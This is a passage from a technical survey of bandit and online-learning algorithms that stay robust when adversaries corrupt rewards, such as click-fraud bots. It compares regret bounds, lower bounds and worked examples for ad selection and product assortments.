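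Xu and Li compared the two approaches by testing CBARBAR against HYBRID, a relative of Tsallis-INF for picking several arms at once. The learner picked three of seven arms in every round. The good arms had means of 0.6 and the others 0.4, and each run lasted 10 million rounds. For each level of corruption, they used two attacks and reported the higher regret.

| Corruption | HYBRID | CBARBAR |
|---|---|---|
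| 0 | 800 | 9,816 |
| 6,000 | 10,544 | 17,046 |
| 30,000 | 44,982 | 43,278 |

The regularised algorithm was twelve times better on clean data but had no advantage under heavy corruption. CBARBAR took 5 minutes and HYBRID took 45, because HYBRID solves an optimisation problem in every round. Xu and Li also set CBARBAR's factor λ to 12, far below the value in their theorem, so the test supports the design of the algorithm more than its stated guarantee. Speed is a weaker objection when the learner picks a single arm, because Tsallis-INF needs only a few Newton steps.

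### When the learner sees every reward

In prediction with expert advice, the learner divides its probability among N experts and then sees the loss of each one. A retailer that buys demand forecasts from several firms, for example, can score all of them once the sales figures arrive. Corruption is less harmful here than in bandit problems, because the learner can find out that an expert's bad record was false without having to choose that expert.

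*Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) studies the multiplicative weights algorithm, which gives each expert a weight of exp(−η·L), where L is the expert's total observed loss and η is the step size. With a step size of √(log N/t) in round t, the expected pseudo-regret on true losses is of order log N/Δ + C, where Δ is the smallest gap. The learner does not need to know Δ or C, and the bound does not grow with T. Ignoring constants, the first term is about 12 for ten experts with gaps of 0.2, compared with 620 for ten ads with bandit feedback.

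If Δ is known, the proof takes only a few lines and uses the same kind of self-limiting argument. For a fixed step size η, a standard bound says that the regret on corrupted losses is at most log N/η plus η times the sum of squared differences between each expert's loss and the best expert's loss, weighted by the learner's probabilities. No squared difference exceeds 1, and a worse expert's gap is at least Δ, so the sum is at most R/Δ, where R is the regret on true losses. Switching to true losses adds up to 2C:

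R ≤ log N/η + 2C + (η/Δ)·R

With η = Δ/2, the last term is R/2. Moving it to the left and doubling gives R ≤ 4·log N/Δ + 4C.

Amir and colleagues also found that an implementation detail can make the algorithm much less robust. The algorithm multiplies the total loss by the current step size, but a programmer might instead multiply each loss by the step size of its own round and add up the results. The two versions perform almost equally well on clean data. But step sizes shrink over time, so the second version gives early losses more weight than later ones, and an early attack takes longer to outweigh. Suppose the true gap between two experts is 0.1, and the adversary makes the worse one look better by 1 in each of the first 190 rounds. In the first version, uncorrupted losses cancel this false lead by about round 2,100, and the regret is about 210. In the second, this takes until about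 round 23,000, and the regret is about 2,300. In general, the second version's regret is at least of order C/Δ.

Ito later sharpened the analysis of the first version, showing that its pseudo-regret on corrupted losses is of order log N/Δ + √(C·log N/Δ). This result implies the bound of Amir and colleagues on true losses but does not follow from it.

### Estimating click rates from corrupted data

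A platform may also want to use the learner's records to estimate how often visitors click on each ad. The usual confidence intervals can be wrong even on clean data, because the learner's choices depend on earlier results. An ad that gets few clicks at first by chance is then shown rarely, so its low average may never recover. According to *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026), the usual intervals become valid in long runs if the share of rounds in which the learner shows each ad settles near a fixed value that does not depend on early luck.

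The paper proves that no algorithm whose regret is at most a constant times √T on all problems can meet this condition. If two ads are equally good, low regret does not require the algorithm to divide the page views between them in any particular way. The remedy is a version of Exp3 that adds a penalty that grows steeply as any arm's probability approaches zero, and also sets a fixed minimum probability for each arm.

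The method tolerates corruption up to K·T^β, where the operator must choose β below 1/2 in advance. The limit makes sense because the adversary can shift the average of a frequently pulled arm by about C/T, while the random error in that average is of order 1/√T. When C is well below √T, the random error dominates and the usual interval stays approximately correct.

This protection sacrifices many clicks. With ten ads, a million page views and β = 0.25, the method tolerates about 316 units of corruption. If the nine inferior ads have gaps of 0.2, the recommended settings give them about 41% of all page views together, which loses about 83,000 clicks. The guarantee also holds only in the limit of long runs. If the best ad has a click rate of 30%, corruption of 316 could still shift its average by half a standard error, and a nominal 95% interval would then contain the true rate only about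 92% of the time. The method suits experiments run mainly for measurement, and a platform that mainly wants clicks would do better with one of the other algorithms.

### The algorithms compared

In the table, log T stands for log(KT/δ) and similar factors, and sums run over the worse arms. All the guarantees assume a weak adversary except the one for widened intervals, which holds even if the adversary sees the draw.

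| Algorithm | Order of regret | Type of regret | Must C be known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widened intervals | KC + Σ log T/Δ | Realised, high probability, true or corrupted rewards | Yes |
| Fast and slow copies | KC·Σ log² T/Δ; Σ log T/Δ on clean data | Realised, high probability, true or corrupted rewards | Yes |
| Multi-layer race | (KC + 1)·Σ log² T/Δ | Realised, high probability, true or corrupted rewards | No |
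| BARBAR | KC + Σ log² T/Δ | Pseudo-regret, high probability, true rewards | No |
| CBARBAR | C + Σ log² T/Δ | Expected pseudo-regret, true rewards | No |
| BARBAT | C + Σ log² T/Δ + K·log(1/Δ_min)·log(K/Δ_min)/Δ_min | Expected pseudo-regret, true rewards | No |
| Tsallis-INF | Σ log T/Δ + √(C·Σ log T/Δ) | Pseudo-regret, corrupted rewards | No |
| Multiplicative weights (all losses visible) | log N/Δ_min + C | Expected pseudo-regret, true losses | No |
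| Regularised Exp3 for inference | K·T^(1/2+β) | Expected regret | Yes, as a limit K·T^β |

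## Adversaries who see the learner's choice, and options described by features

The race, BARBAR and Tsallis-INF all rely on hiding a random draw from the adversary, which is impossible against a strong one. In this section, as in most papers on strong adversaries, C is the strong measure of corruption, which counts only changes to the arm pulled. C∞ is the weak measure, which was C in earlier sections.

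### Why subsampling stops working

Suppose a strong adversary attacks the race in the two-ad example, with click rates of 60% and 50% and a million page views. Whenever the learner shows the better ad, the adversary suppresses any click. It does not need to know which layer the learner has drawn. Each layer drops the better ad after showing it about 550 times. By the end of the run, the nine fastest layers have dropped it, and the learner has shown it only about 5,900 times. The attack takes about 3,500 units of corruption, and the platform loses more than 99,000 clicks. A weak adversary would need about 99,000 units to make nine layers drop the better ad, because it also uses up corruption on rounds that go to other layers.

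BARBAR has the same weakness. If an adversary makes all its changes in an epoch of N rounds on the n pulls of one arm, it shifts that arm's estimated mean by C/n instead of C/N. The learner seldom pulls an arm that looks bad, so the adversary can keep a good arm's estimate low with little corruption.

Wang and colleagues build on earlier attack results to show that any algorithm that learns quickly from clean data without knowing C has this weakness. In the two-ad example, a learner that loses only 790 clicks on clean data shows the weaker ad about 7,900 times. Suppose this ad's true click rate is 70%, and the adversary suppresses its clicks until the rate looks like 50%. That takes an average of 0.2 units of corruption per showing, or about 1,600 in total. The learner receives the same kind of data as before, so it makes the same choices and loses 0.1 clicks in each of the remaining 992,000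 page views. In general, if an algorithm's regret on clean data is R, corruption of order R can make its regret proportional to T. A guarantee like CBARBAR's, which adds the corruption to a squared logarithm, is therefore impossible against a strong adversary unless the learner knows C.

### Upper and lower bounds for K arms

Widened intervals work even when the adversary sees the learner's choice, so their bound of order KC + Σ log T/Δ for a known C still holds. Wang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the term KC. In a simple version of their example, one arm always gives reward 1 and the others always give 0. The adversary changes the reward to 0 on the first C pulls of the good arm. After KC/2 rounds, at least half of the arms have been pulled no more than C times each, and any of them could be the good arm. In the worst case, the learner has lost nearly KC/2 by then. CBARBAR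 loses only order C∞ to a weak adversary, so the losses caused by the two kinds of adversary differ by a factor of K.

If the learner does not know C, it can run elimination in phases, each twice as long as the last and allowing for half as much corruption. Once this allowance falls below the true C, the learner may drop the best arm. But by then a phase lasts at least order T/C rounds, so C units of corruption can shift an arm's average by at most order KC²/T. If the learner drops the best arm, it therefore keeps another whose mean is within about that distance. Over T rounds this adds at most order KC² to the regret, for a total of order √(KT) + KC², ignoring logarithms.

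A simpler rule, which Liu and colleagues describe for the linear models below, gives the same bound. The operator runs the algorithm for a known corruption budget and sets that budget to √(T/K), where K is the number of arms. For ten ads and a million page views, this is about 316 units. Allowing for that much corruption adds about √(KT) to the regret. If the true C is larger, the bound still holds because regret cannot exceed T, which is then less than KC².

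A learner with regret of order √T on clean data cannot improve on the C² term. Corruption C of order √T can make its regret proportional to T, so a bound of the form √T + C^β requires β ≥ 2. A learner that accepts more regret on clean data might do better under corruption. If its regret on clean data is of order T^(3/4), for example, the lower bound on the corruption term falls to C^(4/3).

Wang and colleagues also run about log₂ T copies of widened intervals, each with a different allowance, and let another bandit algorithm choose among them. This gives bounds that multiply C by a power of T. The table shows these bounds for ten ads, nine with gaps of 0.2, over a million page views. It omits constants and any logarithms not shown in the bounds.

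| Does the learner know C? | Order of regret | C = 30 | C = 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Σ log T/Δ + KC | 920 | 2,500 |
| Yes | √(KT(log T + C)) | 21,000 | 45,000 |
| No | √(KT) + KC² | 12,000 | 364,000 |
| No | √(KC)·T^(2/3) | 173,000 | 436,000 |
| No | KC√T | 300,000 | 1.9 million |

Showing a wrong ad every time would lose 200,000 clicks, so when C = 190 only the bounds for a known budget are informative. The last two bounds cover only pseudo-regret and are never the best choice in this example.

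### Options described by features

A platform with thousands of ads cannot learn about each one separately. In a linear bandit, a list x of d numbers, called features, describes each option, and the option's mean reward is a weighted sum of them, x·θ. The learner knows the features but not the weights θ. Each result also gives information about other ads with similar features. In the contextual version, the options and their features change from round to round, for example depending on the visitor. Regret then compares the learner's choice with the best option available in that round. On clean data, regret is of order d√T, however many options there are.

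The standard method estimates θ by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights. It keeps a matrix Σ, which starts as the identity matrix and grows by xxᵀ after each record. The uncertainty of an option x is

u(x) = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x),

which is large if the learner has seldom tried anything like x. As in UCB1, the learner picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate, here the estimated reward plus β·u(x). The factor β has to cover the error in the estimated weights.

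Rare features are vulnerable because a single false click can change their estimated weights substantially. Suppose an ad can have a photo, a discount offer, or both. A photo adds 0.3 to the click rate, and a discount adds 0.2. The learner has shown photo-only ads 999 times and discount-only ads 4 times. These ads share no features, so the regression estimates each weight separately, as the number of clicks divided by one more than the number of showings. One false click on a photo-only ad raises the photo's estimated weight by 0.001, but one on a discount-only ad raises the discount's estimated weight by 0.2, which equals its true value. The discount error also affects the estimates for ads with both features.

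Earlier methods allowed for such errors by adding a multiple of C to β in every round. Since the uncertainties can add up to order √(dT) over a run, this multiplies C by √T in the regret bound.

### Weighting records by uncertainty

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, removed the factor √T by giving less weight to records from uncertain directions. A record of option x enters the regression with weight

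w = min(1, α/u(x)), where α is about √d/C.

The weight limits the effect of false records without the learner trying to identify them. An unweighted false record can increase the error that β must cover by up to u(x) times the size of the change made to the record. With the weight, the increase is at most α times that size. All the corruption together then adds at most αC = √d, which is no more than the usual allowance for noise, so β stays of order √d.

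In the example with d = 2 and C = 10, α is about 0.14. The first discount-only record gets a weight of 0.14 and the fourth 0.17. A false click on the fourth showing now moves the discount's estimated weight by 0.10 instead of 0.20. The estimate is also less certain because the records count for less, so u rises from 0.45 to 0.78. The error therefore falls from 45% of the uncertainty to 13%, and the learner keeps testing discounts. After nearly 90 showings of discount-only ads, new records count in full.

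The regret bound follows from adding up the uncertainties, since the regret in each round is at most 2β·u(x). In rounds with full weight, the uncertainties sum to at most order √(dT). Multiplying by β gives d√T. In the other rounds w = α/u, so u equals w·u²/α. The sum of w·u² is only of order d, because each record reduces the uncertainty in its own direction. These uncertainties therefore sum to order d/α = √d·C, and multiplying by β gives dC. The total pseudo-regret on true rewards, ignoring logarithms, is of

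order d√T + dC.

Earlier lower bounds show that neither term can be smaller in general. For problems where every suboptimal option is worse than the best one by at least Δ, He and colleagues also give a bound of order d²/Δ + dC.

An operator who does not know C can set the allowance to √T. The regret then stays of order d√T as long as C is at most √T, which is 1,000 units in a run of a million page views. The guarantee no longer holds for larger C. He et al. prove that any algorithm with regret R on clean data can suffer regret proportional to T once C reaches order R/d. The factor d appears because the learner must divide its exploration among d directions, and the adversary can attack the one it explores least.

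Here too, an adversary can do more damage if it chooses which rounds to corrupt. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2020) considers a feature that is present in only a share ε of the records. An adversary who may corrupt any share ε of the records can corrupt exactly those, and no method can then recover the feature's weight. If the corrupted records are chosen at random, as in Huber's model, most records of every feature stay uncorrupted as long as ε is below one half. The paper's algorithm alternates between fitting a regression and reweighting the records, while requiring that the reweighted records still cover every direction nearly as well as an uncorrupted random sample would.

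### Two ways of counting the corruption

Liu and colleagues compare the bound of He and colleagues with one based on C∞. For a fixed set of options, their algorithm has regret of order d√T + √d·C∞, which is also the best possible in general. The algorithm eliminates options in epochs. Within each epoch, it draws every option from one fixed distribution, chosen to minimize the largest uncertainty among the remaining options.

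The difference between d and √d comes from the learner's random draw of an option. To estimate one option's reward, the learner multiplies each observed reward by a factor that depends on the option drawn. This factor can be as large as d, but its root-mean-square size over the draw is at most √d. Under the weak measure, a change uses the same amount of the adversary's budget whichever option the learner draws, so only the factor's typical size matters. Under the strong measure, the adversary can save its budget for the draws with the largest factors.

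C is never larger than C∞, but its multiplier is larger, so either bound can be the smaller one. For example, the 200 boycott bots, which suppress clicks on one of five ads, use about 12 units under the strong measure (C) and 60 under the weak one (C∞). If each ad has its own feature, d is 5, and the corruption terms are 5 × 12 = 60 for the strong measure and √5 × 60 ≈ 134 for the weak one. The strong measure gives the better bound because the bots affect only one ad. If they instead changed all five ads' rewards by the same amount, for a total of 60 under both measures, the terms would be 300 and 134, and the weak measure would give the better bound.

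Only a randomised algorithm can attain the term √d·C∞. If the adversary can predict the learner's choice, it can corrupt only that option. C∞ then equals C, and the lower bound with dC applies. The weighting method of He and colleagues therefore cannot attain √d·C∞, because it is not randomised. When Liu and colleagues wrote, it was not known whether any algorithm could attain this term for options that change from round to round.

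A general technique by Wei and colleagues removes the need to know C∞, though it increases the regret bound by a logarithmic factor. No such technique can exist for C, because no algorithm can keep regret to order d√T + dC for every unknown C. An operator therefore needs an estimate of the corruption when facing someone who edits click records, but not when facing a botnet.

### Rewards that an adversary also changes

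In the models so far, the true weights θ stay fixed. Liu and colleagues also studied a harder problem, in which one adversary sets new weights in every round and a strong adversary corrupts what the learner observes. The strong adversary adds difficulty because its changes can depend on the option drawn and regret counts only true rewards. Their regret bound was of order d^1.5·√T + dC, and they left open whether d√T + dC was possible.

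In October 2026, Di and Gu proved that it is, for a known C. Their method belongs to the same regularised family as Tsallis-INF, but it does not divide rewards by the probability of the draw, which is the step that a strong adversary exploits. Each option instead has a radius, which never decreases and governs how strongly a single record can affect the option's estimate. A bonus in the regulariser, scaled by these radii, offsets the error that remains. With K options, the realised regret on true rewards is, with high probability and ignoring logarithms other than log K, of

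order √(dT log K) + dC.

For 1,000 ads with ten features and a million page views, the first term is about 8,300 clicks, compared with 31,600 for the earlier bound. If every option has its own feature, d equals K, and the bound becomes √(KT log K) + KC for ordinary bandits. Yang and colleagues had proved nearly the same bound in 2020 for true rewards fixed in advance. For an infinite set of options, Di and Gu replace the set with a fine grid and obtain d√T + dC. The grid grows exponentially with d, so finding a fast algorithm with this bound remains an open problem.

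### Heavy-tailed noise

Order values or viewing times can include extreme but uncorrupted records, which ordinary least squares handles badly. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, March 2026) presents a method for data with both such noise and a strong adversary. The method uses the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a single extreme record has limited influence. It also divides each error by a scale that grows with C and with the option's uncertainty. Where corruption determines the scale, this division has the same effect as the weights of He and colleagues.

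The bound depends on how heavy the tails are. Suppose the average of |noise|^p is finite for some p between 1 and 2. Ignoring logarithms, regret is then of

order d·T^(1/p) + d·T^(1/p − 1/2)·C, for C of at least 1.

With p = 2, this is again d√T + dC. With p = 1.5 and a million rounds, the first term and the loss from each unit of corruption are both ten times larger. The operator has to give the method upper limits on C and the noise level, but not their exact values.

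An earlier method by Yu and colleagues requires noise with finite variance and solves an optimisation problem over all past records in every round. Tani and Futami compared it with the new method over 5,000 rounds, with ten features and 20 options per round. Their adversary reversed the sign of the mean reward until it had used 100 units of corruption. With finite-variance noise, both methods had similar regret, but the new one ran several orders of magnitude faster. With heavier-tailed noise, the older method's regret grew almost in proportion to time, even without corruption. The new method's regret grew more slowly, with or without corruption.

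### Clicks and other curved responses

A click rate must lie between 0 and 1, but a weighted sum can fall outside that range. Models for clicks therefore pass the sum through an S-shaped logistic curve, which is steep near a rate of 0.5 and almost flat near 0 and 1. On the flat parts, a large change in the weights barely changes the click rate, so each record gives little information about the weights.

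*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits*, from February 2026, adapts the weighting to such curves. When it measures the uncertainty of an option, it counts each past record in proportion to the slope of the curve at the estimated weights. The algorithm updates its estimate once per round without storing old records. Let v be the variance of a click on the best option, and κ the inverse of the smallest slope that the model allows. If v is the same in every round and the platform knows C, pseudo-regret is, ignoring logarithms, of

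order d√(vT) + d(1 + κ)C + d²κ, for C of at least 1.

If the best ad's click rate is 1%, v is about 0.01, so the first term is about a tenth of the usual d√T. But the slope at that rate is also about 0.01, so κ is at least 100, and the corruption term is at least 100 times as large as in the linear model. The paper's lower bound for corruption is only dC.

This algorithm can actually incur the factor κ. Suppose one option has a click rate of 50% and another a rate of 1%. Ten units of corruption can erase the second option's clicks for about 1,000 showings. The lack of clicks should make the learner abandon this option, but it moves the estimate to the flat end of the curve, where the algorithm gives each new record very little weight. The option stays so uncertain that the learner keeps showing it, and the expected regret is of order κC. It is an open question whether another algorithm can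 reduce the corruption term to dC.

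## How much regret no algorithm can avoid

When regret is measured on true rewards, even the best guarantees so far contain a term proportional to C. Lower bounds hold for every learner, so they can show whether this term is unavoidable. That depends on which rewards are used to measure regret and on whether regret is averaged over runs.

### Rounds in which two arms look the same

Lykouris and colleagues give the simplest argument. Without corruption, one arm always gives reward 1 and the other always gives 0. For the first C rounds, the adversary makes both arms give the same reward. The learner can only guess which arm is better during those rounds, so it loses C/2 on average, measured by the uncorrupted rewards.

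The bound requires that the learner not know in advance which arm is good. A learner that always started with the first arm would lose nothing if that arm were good and C if it were bad. The bound covers two problems, identical except that the arms are swapped, and every learner loses at least C/2 on average in one of them. Regret must also count true rewards, because both arms earn the same corrupted reward in the corrupted rounds, so no choice would lose anything there if regret counted corrupted rewards. The run must also last at least C rounds.

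The argument needs no other conditions. The bound holds even for a weak adversary that fixes all its changes before the run, and it holds if the learner knows the value of C or even which rounds are corrupted. Lykouris and colleagues add that the bound holds however well the learner does on clean data.

The gap of 1 only simplifies the arithmetic. Take the two ads with click rates of 60% and 50%, and suppose that one page view in eleven comes from a bot that never clicks on the better ad and always clicks on the weaker one. Both ads then have an observed click rate of 54.5%. With 10,000 visits, the bots can keep this up for 110,000 page views. The platform shows the weaker ad in about half of the 100,000 genuine views and loses 5,000 clicks. Each bot visit again costs half a click, because a smaller gap takes a smaller share of bots to hide. (The same reasoning applies to a retailer choosing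 which products to display.)

An adversary that can edit individual records does even more damage. It swaps the two results in one in six of the page views where an ordinary visitor would click on the better ad but not on the weaker one. If clicks on the two ads are independent, these swaps occur in 5% of all page views, and both click rates become 55%. A budget of C = 10,000 then lasts for 200,000 page views, and the platform loses 10,000 clicks. The loss is C instead of C/2 because C includes only the largest change in each round, so moving both ads by 0.05 uses half as much of the budget as moving one of them by 0.1. On true rewards, the guarantees of CBARBAR and Tsallis-INF therefore have the best possible order in C.

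### Why fast learners are easier to mislead

When regret is measured on the corrupted rewards, hiding the gap between the arms does not increase it. Lykouris and colleagues prove a separate lower bound for this case, using a technique that Auer and Chiang developed for fully adversarial data. The bound applies only to learners whose pseudo-regret on clean data is at most a constant times log T/Δ for every two-armed problem.

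Consider such a learner with two ads, A and B, which have click rates of 40% and 50%. The proof has four steps:

1. On clean data, the learner shows A only order log T/Δ² times, since each showing loses Δ.
2. Divide the run into stretches, each ending at three times the round where it began. The number of stretches is also of order log T, so at least one of them contains only order 1/Δ² showings of A, however long the run is. Let S be the round where this stretch begins.
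3. Now suppose that A's true click rate is 60%, and that an adversary lowers it to 40% for the first S rounds and then stops. Until round S, the learner receives the same kind of data as in the clean problem, so it behaves in the same way.
4. Between rounds S and 3S, only showings of A can reveal the change, and the learner makes very few. With a probability that does not shrink as T grows, it continues to show B almost all the time.

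In the first S rounds, B earns more than the corrupted A, so the learner gains 0.1 clicks per round relative to always showing A. In the next 2S rounds, it loses 0.1 clicks per round. Its net loss is about 0.1S clicks, or ΔS in general. The stretches have to triple in length because if they only doubled, the early gain would cancel the later loss. The proof sets aside a fifth of the net loss for chance fluctuations.

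Theorem 4 of Lykouris and colleagues gives realised regret of order C with constant probability, where C = S because the adversary may change the reward by up to 1 in each of the S rounds. The theorem guarantees that this holds for some value of C between any two powers of T, such as T^(1/2) and T^(5/6), which are 1,000 and 100,000 in a run of a million page views. It does not cover every value of C because the adversary has to find a stretch with few tests. The result holds even if the learner knows that the corruption is either 0 or C.

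The lower bound is tight in C but not in the gap Δ. Lykouris and colleagues compare it with their two-copy algorithm, whose regret in this setting is of order C·log(T/δ)/Δ. But the proof of the lower bound treats Δ as a constant and establishes a loss of only order ΔC. Part of this difference comes from how corruption is counted. The adversary changes only 2Δ clicks per round on average, so the loss is about half of the expected corruption, whatever the gap.

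Good performance on clean data makes the attack possible because a learner achieves low regret by testing bad-looking arms rarely. A rough calculation for the two ads shows how much this matters. A UCB-type learner that explores as little as the limit of Lai and Robbins allows continues to show the wrong ad until round 3S in about 3% of runs. UCB1 tests bad-looking ads about four times as often and loses about four times as many clicks on clean data. Its chance of missing the change is roughly one in a million. (This adversary only lowers A's click rate to 40%. The harsher attacks on UCB described earlier still succeed.)

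Theorem 5 extends the argument to learners whose clean regret is of order (log T)^(1+α)/Δ, with α below 1. In some stretch, such a learner tests the bad-looking arm only order (log T)^α times, so its chance of missing the change is at least exp(−c·(log T)^α) for some constant c. This chance shrinks more slowly than any negative power of T, so the theorem still gives large expected positive regret, which is the average over runs with negative regret counted as zero. At α = 1, the chance of missing the change can shrink like a negative power of T, and the argument fails. The race and BARBAR have guarantees with a squared logarithm on clean data, so Theorem 5 does not apply to them. Lykouris and colleagues suggest looking for a smaller dependence on C either by accepting a higher power of the logarithm or by turning to pseudo-regret.

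Rare testing is a greater weakness if the adversary sees the learner's choice, as Wang and colleagues' result for strong adversaries showed. Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues had proved a similar result in *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions* (2020) for learners with regret of order √T on clean data.

### Why both a linear and a square-root cost can be right

Ito proves that the best possible dependence on corruption is a square root for pseudo-regret, which averages over all runs. This does not contradict Theorem 4, which also counts corrupted rewards but concerns realised regret in unlucky runs.

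The attack in Theorem 4 shows the difference. The adversary changes 0.2 clicks per page view on average, so an attack with an expected corruption of C = 10,000 lasts for S = 50,000 page views. The table gives the platform's approximate regret if it shows only B until the round in the first column and only A afterwards.

| Round of the switch to A | Regret on corrupted rewards | Regret on true rewards |
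|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | −5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 150,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |

Ignoring constants, the guarantee for Tsallis-INF limits its pseudo-regret on corrupted rewards to about 1,300 clicks. A single run with a regret of 5,000 does not violate this limit, because runs in which the learner recovers early have negative regret and bring down the average. On true rewards, these runs do not offset the loss, and even a learner that recovers immediately loses 5,000 clicks.

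To prove that pseudo-regret must still grow with √C, Ito uses an attack that shrinks the gap without closing it. If the adversary closed the gap completely, the learner would lose nothing on corrupted rewards. If it left a large gap, the learner would soon find the best arm. The most costly choice is a gap just too small to detect, as in the proof of the √(KT) limit. Over n rounds, such a gap costs order √(Kn). A budget of C can keep the gap this small for about C/Δ rounds, so the regret is of order √(CK/Δ). Including the cost of learning on clean data and the limit set by the horizon, Ito's lower bound on pseudo-regret is of

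order min(K/Δ + √(CK/Δ), √(KT)), for K ≥ 4 and Δ < 1/4.

If the learner sees the losses of all N experts, the lower bound is of order log N/Δ + √(C·log N/Δ), capped at √(T·log N). This matches the upper bound for multiplicative weights up to a constant. Ito notes that the bound of Amir and colleagues, which is linear in C, is also tight when regret is measured on the true losses. According to Ito, the square-root bound is the first theoretical evidence that multiplicative weights withstands corruption better than following the expert with the best record.

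A lower bound from November 2026 covers even simpler problems. Zhao and Tan (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, consider two options, 1 and −1, whose losses are the option times an unknown weight. (FTRL, for "follow the regularised leader", is the family of methods that includes Tsallis-INF.) Either option reveals the sign of the weight equally well, so the learner never has to try a bad option to gain information. Even so, every learner has a pseudo-regret on corrupted losses of at least

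(1/16)·min(√T, √(C/Δ)), for C ≥ 1/Δ and T ≥ 1/Δ²,

in one of two mirror-image problems.

The same attack works on the two ads with click rates of 60% and 50%. With C = 10,000, the adversary can shrink the gap from 0.1 to about 0.00056 for 200,000 page views. No learner can reliably detect such a small gap in that time. In one of the two mirror-image cases, the learner shows the weaker ad in at least a quarter of the page views, or 50,000 times. These showings lose 28 clicks if measured by the corrupted rewards (0.00056 each) and 5,000 if measured by the true rewards (0.1 each). The difference of 4,972 clicks is within the maximum of 2C, or 20,000.

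| Lower bound | Regret it applies to | Condition on the learner | Clicks lost at C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap hidden completely | Average over runs, true rewards | None | 10,000 |
| Lykouris and colleagues, Theorem 4 | Realised, corrupted rewards | Order log T/Δ on clean data | 5,000 in an unlucky run |
| Ito | Pseudo-regret, corrupted rewards | None | 22 |
| Zhao and Tan | Pseudo-regret, corrupted rewards | None | 20 |

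Ito's figure is for ten ads with gaps of 0.2 and includes the constant 1/32 from the proof. The other rows are for the two ads, and the last uses Zhao and Tan's general formula, which is slightly weaker than the calculation above. For click fraud, only the first row describes the platform's actual loss. The square root matters for surges of genuine demand.

### Gaps between the lower and upper bounds

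The upper bound for Tsallis-INF has a factor of log T under the square root that Ito's lower bound for bandits lacks. Ignoring constants, with ten ads, gaps of 0.2 and C = 10,000, the corruption term is about 700 clicks in the lower bound and 2,500 in the upper bound, or 1,200 in the upper bound's sharper version. Ito conjectured that the upper bound has the right order and that the lower bound can be improved to include the logarithm, at least for learners that do well on every clean problem.

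An algorithm of Zhao and Tan now casts doubt on this conjecture. For a finite set of options with d features and a single best option, its pseudo-regret on corrupted losses is of

order c*·log K·log T + √(C·d·log K)/Δ^(129/256) + M,

where Δ is the smallest gap, c* measures the regret needed to gather enough information on clean data, and M depends on neither T nor C. An ordinary bandit is the special case in which each arm has its own feature, so d = K. The corruption term then contains no log T. For random rewards that an adversary corrupts, the logarithm therefore appears to be unnecessary in long runs. Ito's conjecture covers a broader class of environments, where it may still hold. The improvement is of little practical use so far, because the proof allows M to be astronomically large.

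Zhao and Tan's upper and lower bounds depend on the gap in almost the same way. The exponent is 129/256 in the upper bound and 1/2 in the lower bound, so their dependence on the gap differs by a factor of Δ^(−1/256). This is less than 1.01 for a gap of 0.1 and only about 1.06 for a gap of one in a million. The factor √(d·log K), which appears only in the upper bound, makes a bigger difference. The lower bound also shows that no algorithm can guarantee a corruption term of order √(c*·C) in general. Such a term would be a natural improvement, since c* can be small even when the smallest gap is tiny.

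With infinitely many options, even the square root can be out of reach. Zhao and Tan obtain a bound of order √C·log C when every option's gap is at least proportional to its distance from the best option. This condition fails on a disc, for example, where moving a short distance along the edge from the best option costs only about the square of that distance. For one problem in two dimensions that violates the condition, they prove that every learner's regret is at least of order

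min(C^(4/3)/T^(1/3), T^(1/3)).

When C is about √T, this equals C^(2/3). In a run of a million rounds with C = 1,000, it is about 100, compared with 32 for √C.

When regret is measured on true rewards, the main gap that closed in 2026 was for linear bandits with changing weights and a strong adversary, where Di and Gu matched the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. For click models with an S-shaped curve, the corruption term in *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* still differs from the lower bound by a factor of κ.

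Di and Gu assume a fixed set of options, so their result does not settle the question Liu and colleagues left open about options that change from round to round. For changing options under the weak measure C∞, the best corruption term Liu and colleagues knew was d·C∞, while the lower bound has √d·C∞. With ten features and C∞ = 10,000, these terms are 100,000 and about 31,600 clicks, ignoring constants.

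## The algorithm of Chen et al. for assortments with outlier customers

The learners described so far pick one option in each round, but a shop usually displays several products at once, and each product affects the others' sales. Chen and colleagues study a shop that stocks N products, shows each of T customers an assortment of at most k products, and observes only what the customer buys. Up to εT of the customers are outliers.

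### How customers choose

Typical customers follow the multinomial logit model, a common model of choice in economics and marketing. Each product i has a revenue r_i between 0 and 1, which the shop knows, and a preference weight v_i between 0 and 1, which it does not know. Buying nothing has a weight of 1. A customer who sees the assortment S buys at most one product, and chooses product i with probability

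v_i/(1 + Σ v_j), where the sum runs over the products in S.

The expected revenue of the assortment is therefore

R(S) = Σ r_i·v_i/(1 + Σ v_i).

In the published version of the paper, Chen and colleagues give an example with three products and room for two. The products, here called A, B and C, have revenues of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 and weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

| Products shown | Purchases | No purchase | Expected revenue |
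|---|---|---|---|
| C | C 50% | 50% | 0.30 |
| A and B | A 25%, B 25% | 50% | 0.175 |
| A and C | A 20%, C 40% | 40% | 0.28 |
| B and C | B 20%, C 40% | 40% | 0.34 |

Adding A to a display of C lowers revenue, because some customers who would have bought C buy the much less profitable A instead. The best assortment is B and C.

In every row of the table, the share of customers who buy a product divided by the share who buy nothing equals the product's weight. For A, this ratio is 25/50 in one row and 20/40 in another. So the shop can learn a product's weight from any assortment that contains it, and has only N weights to learn.

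Outliers may choose by any rule, and the adversary that controls them may react to all earlier assortments and purchases. But the adversary is weak, because it must decide whether the next customer is an outlier, and how that customer would respond to each assortment, before the shop draws that customer's assortment.

### Why standard methods fail

The number of assortments can be too large for the most direct approach, which is to treat each assortment as an arm and use one of the earlier algorithms. If a shop has 100 products and room for ten, there are about 17 trillion assortments of ten products, so with a million customers it could try only a tiny fraction of them.

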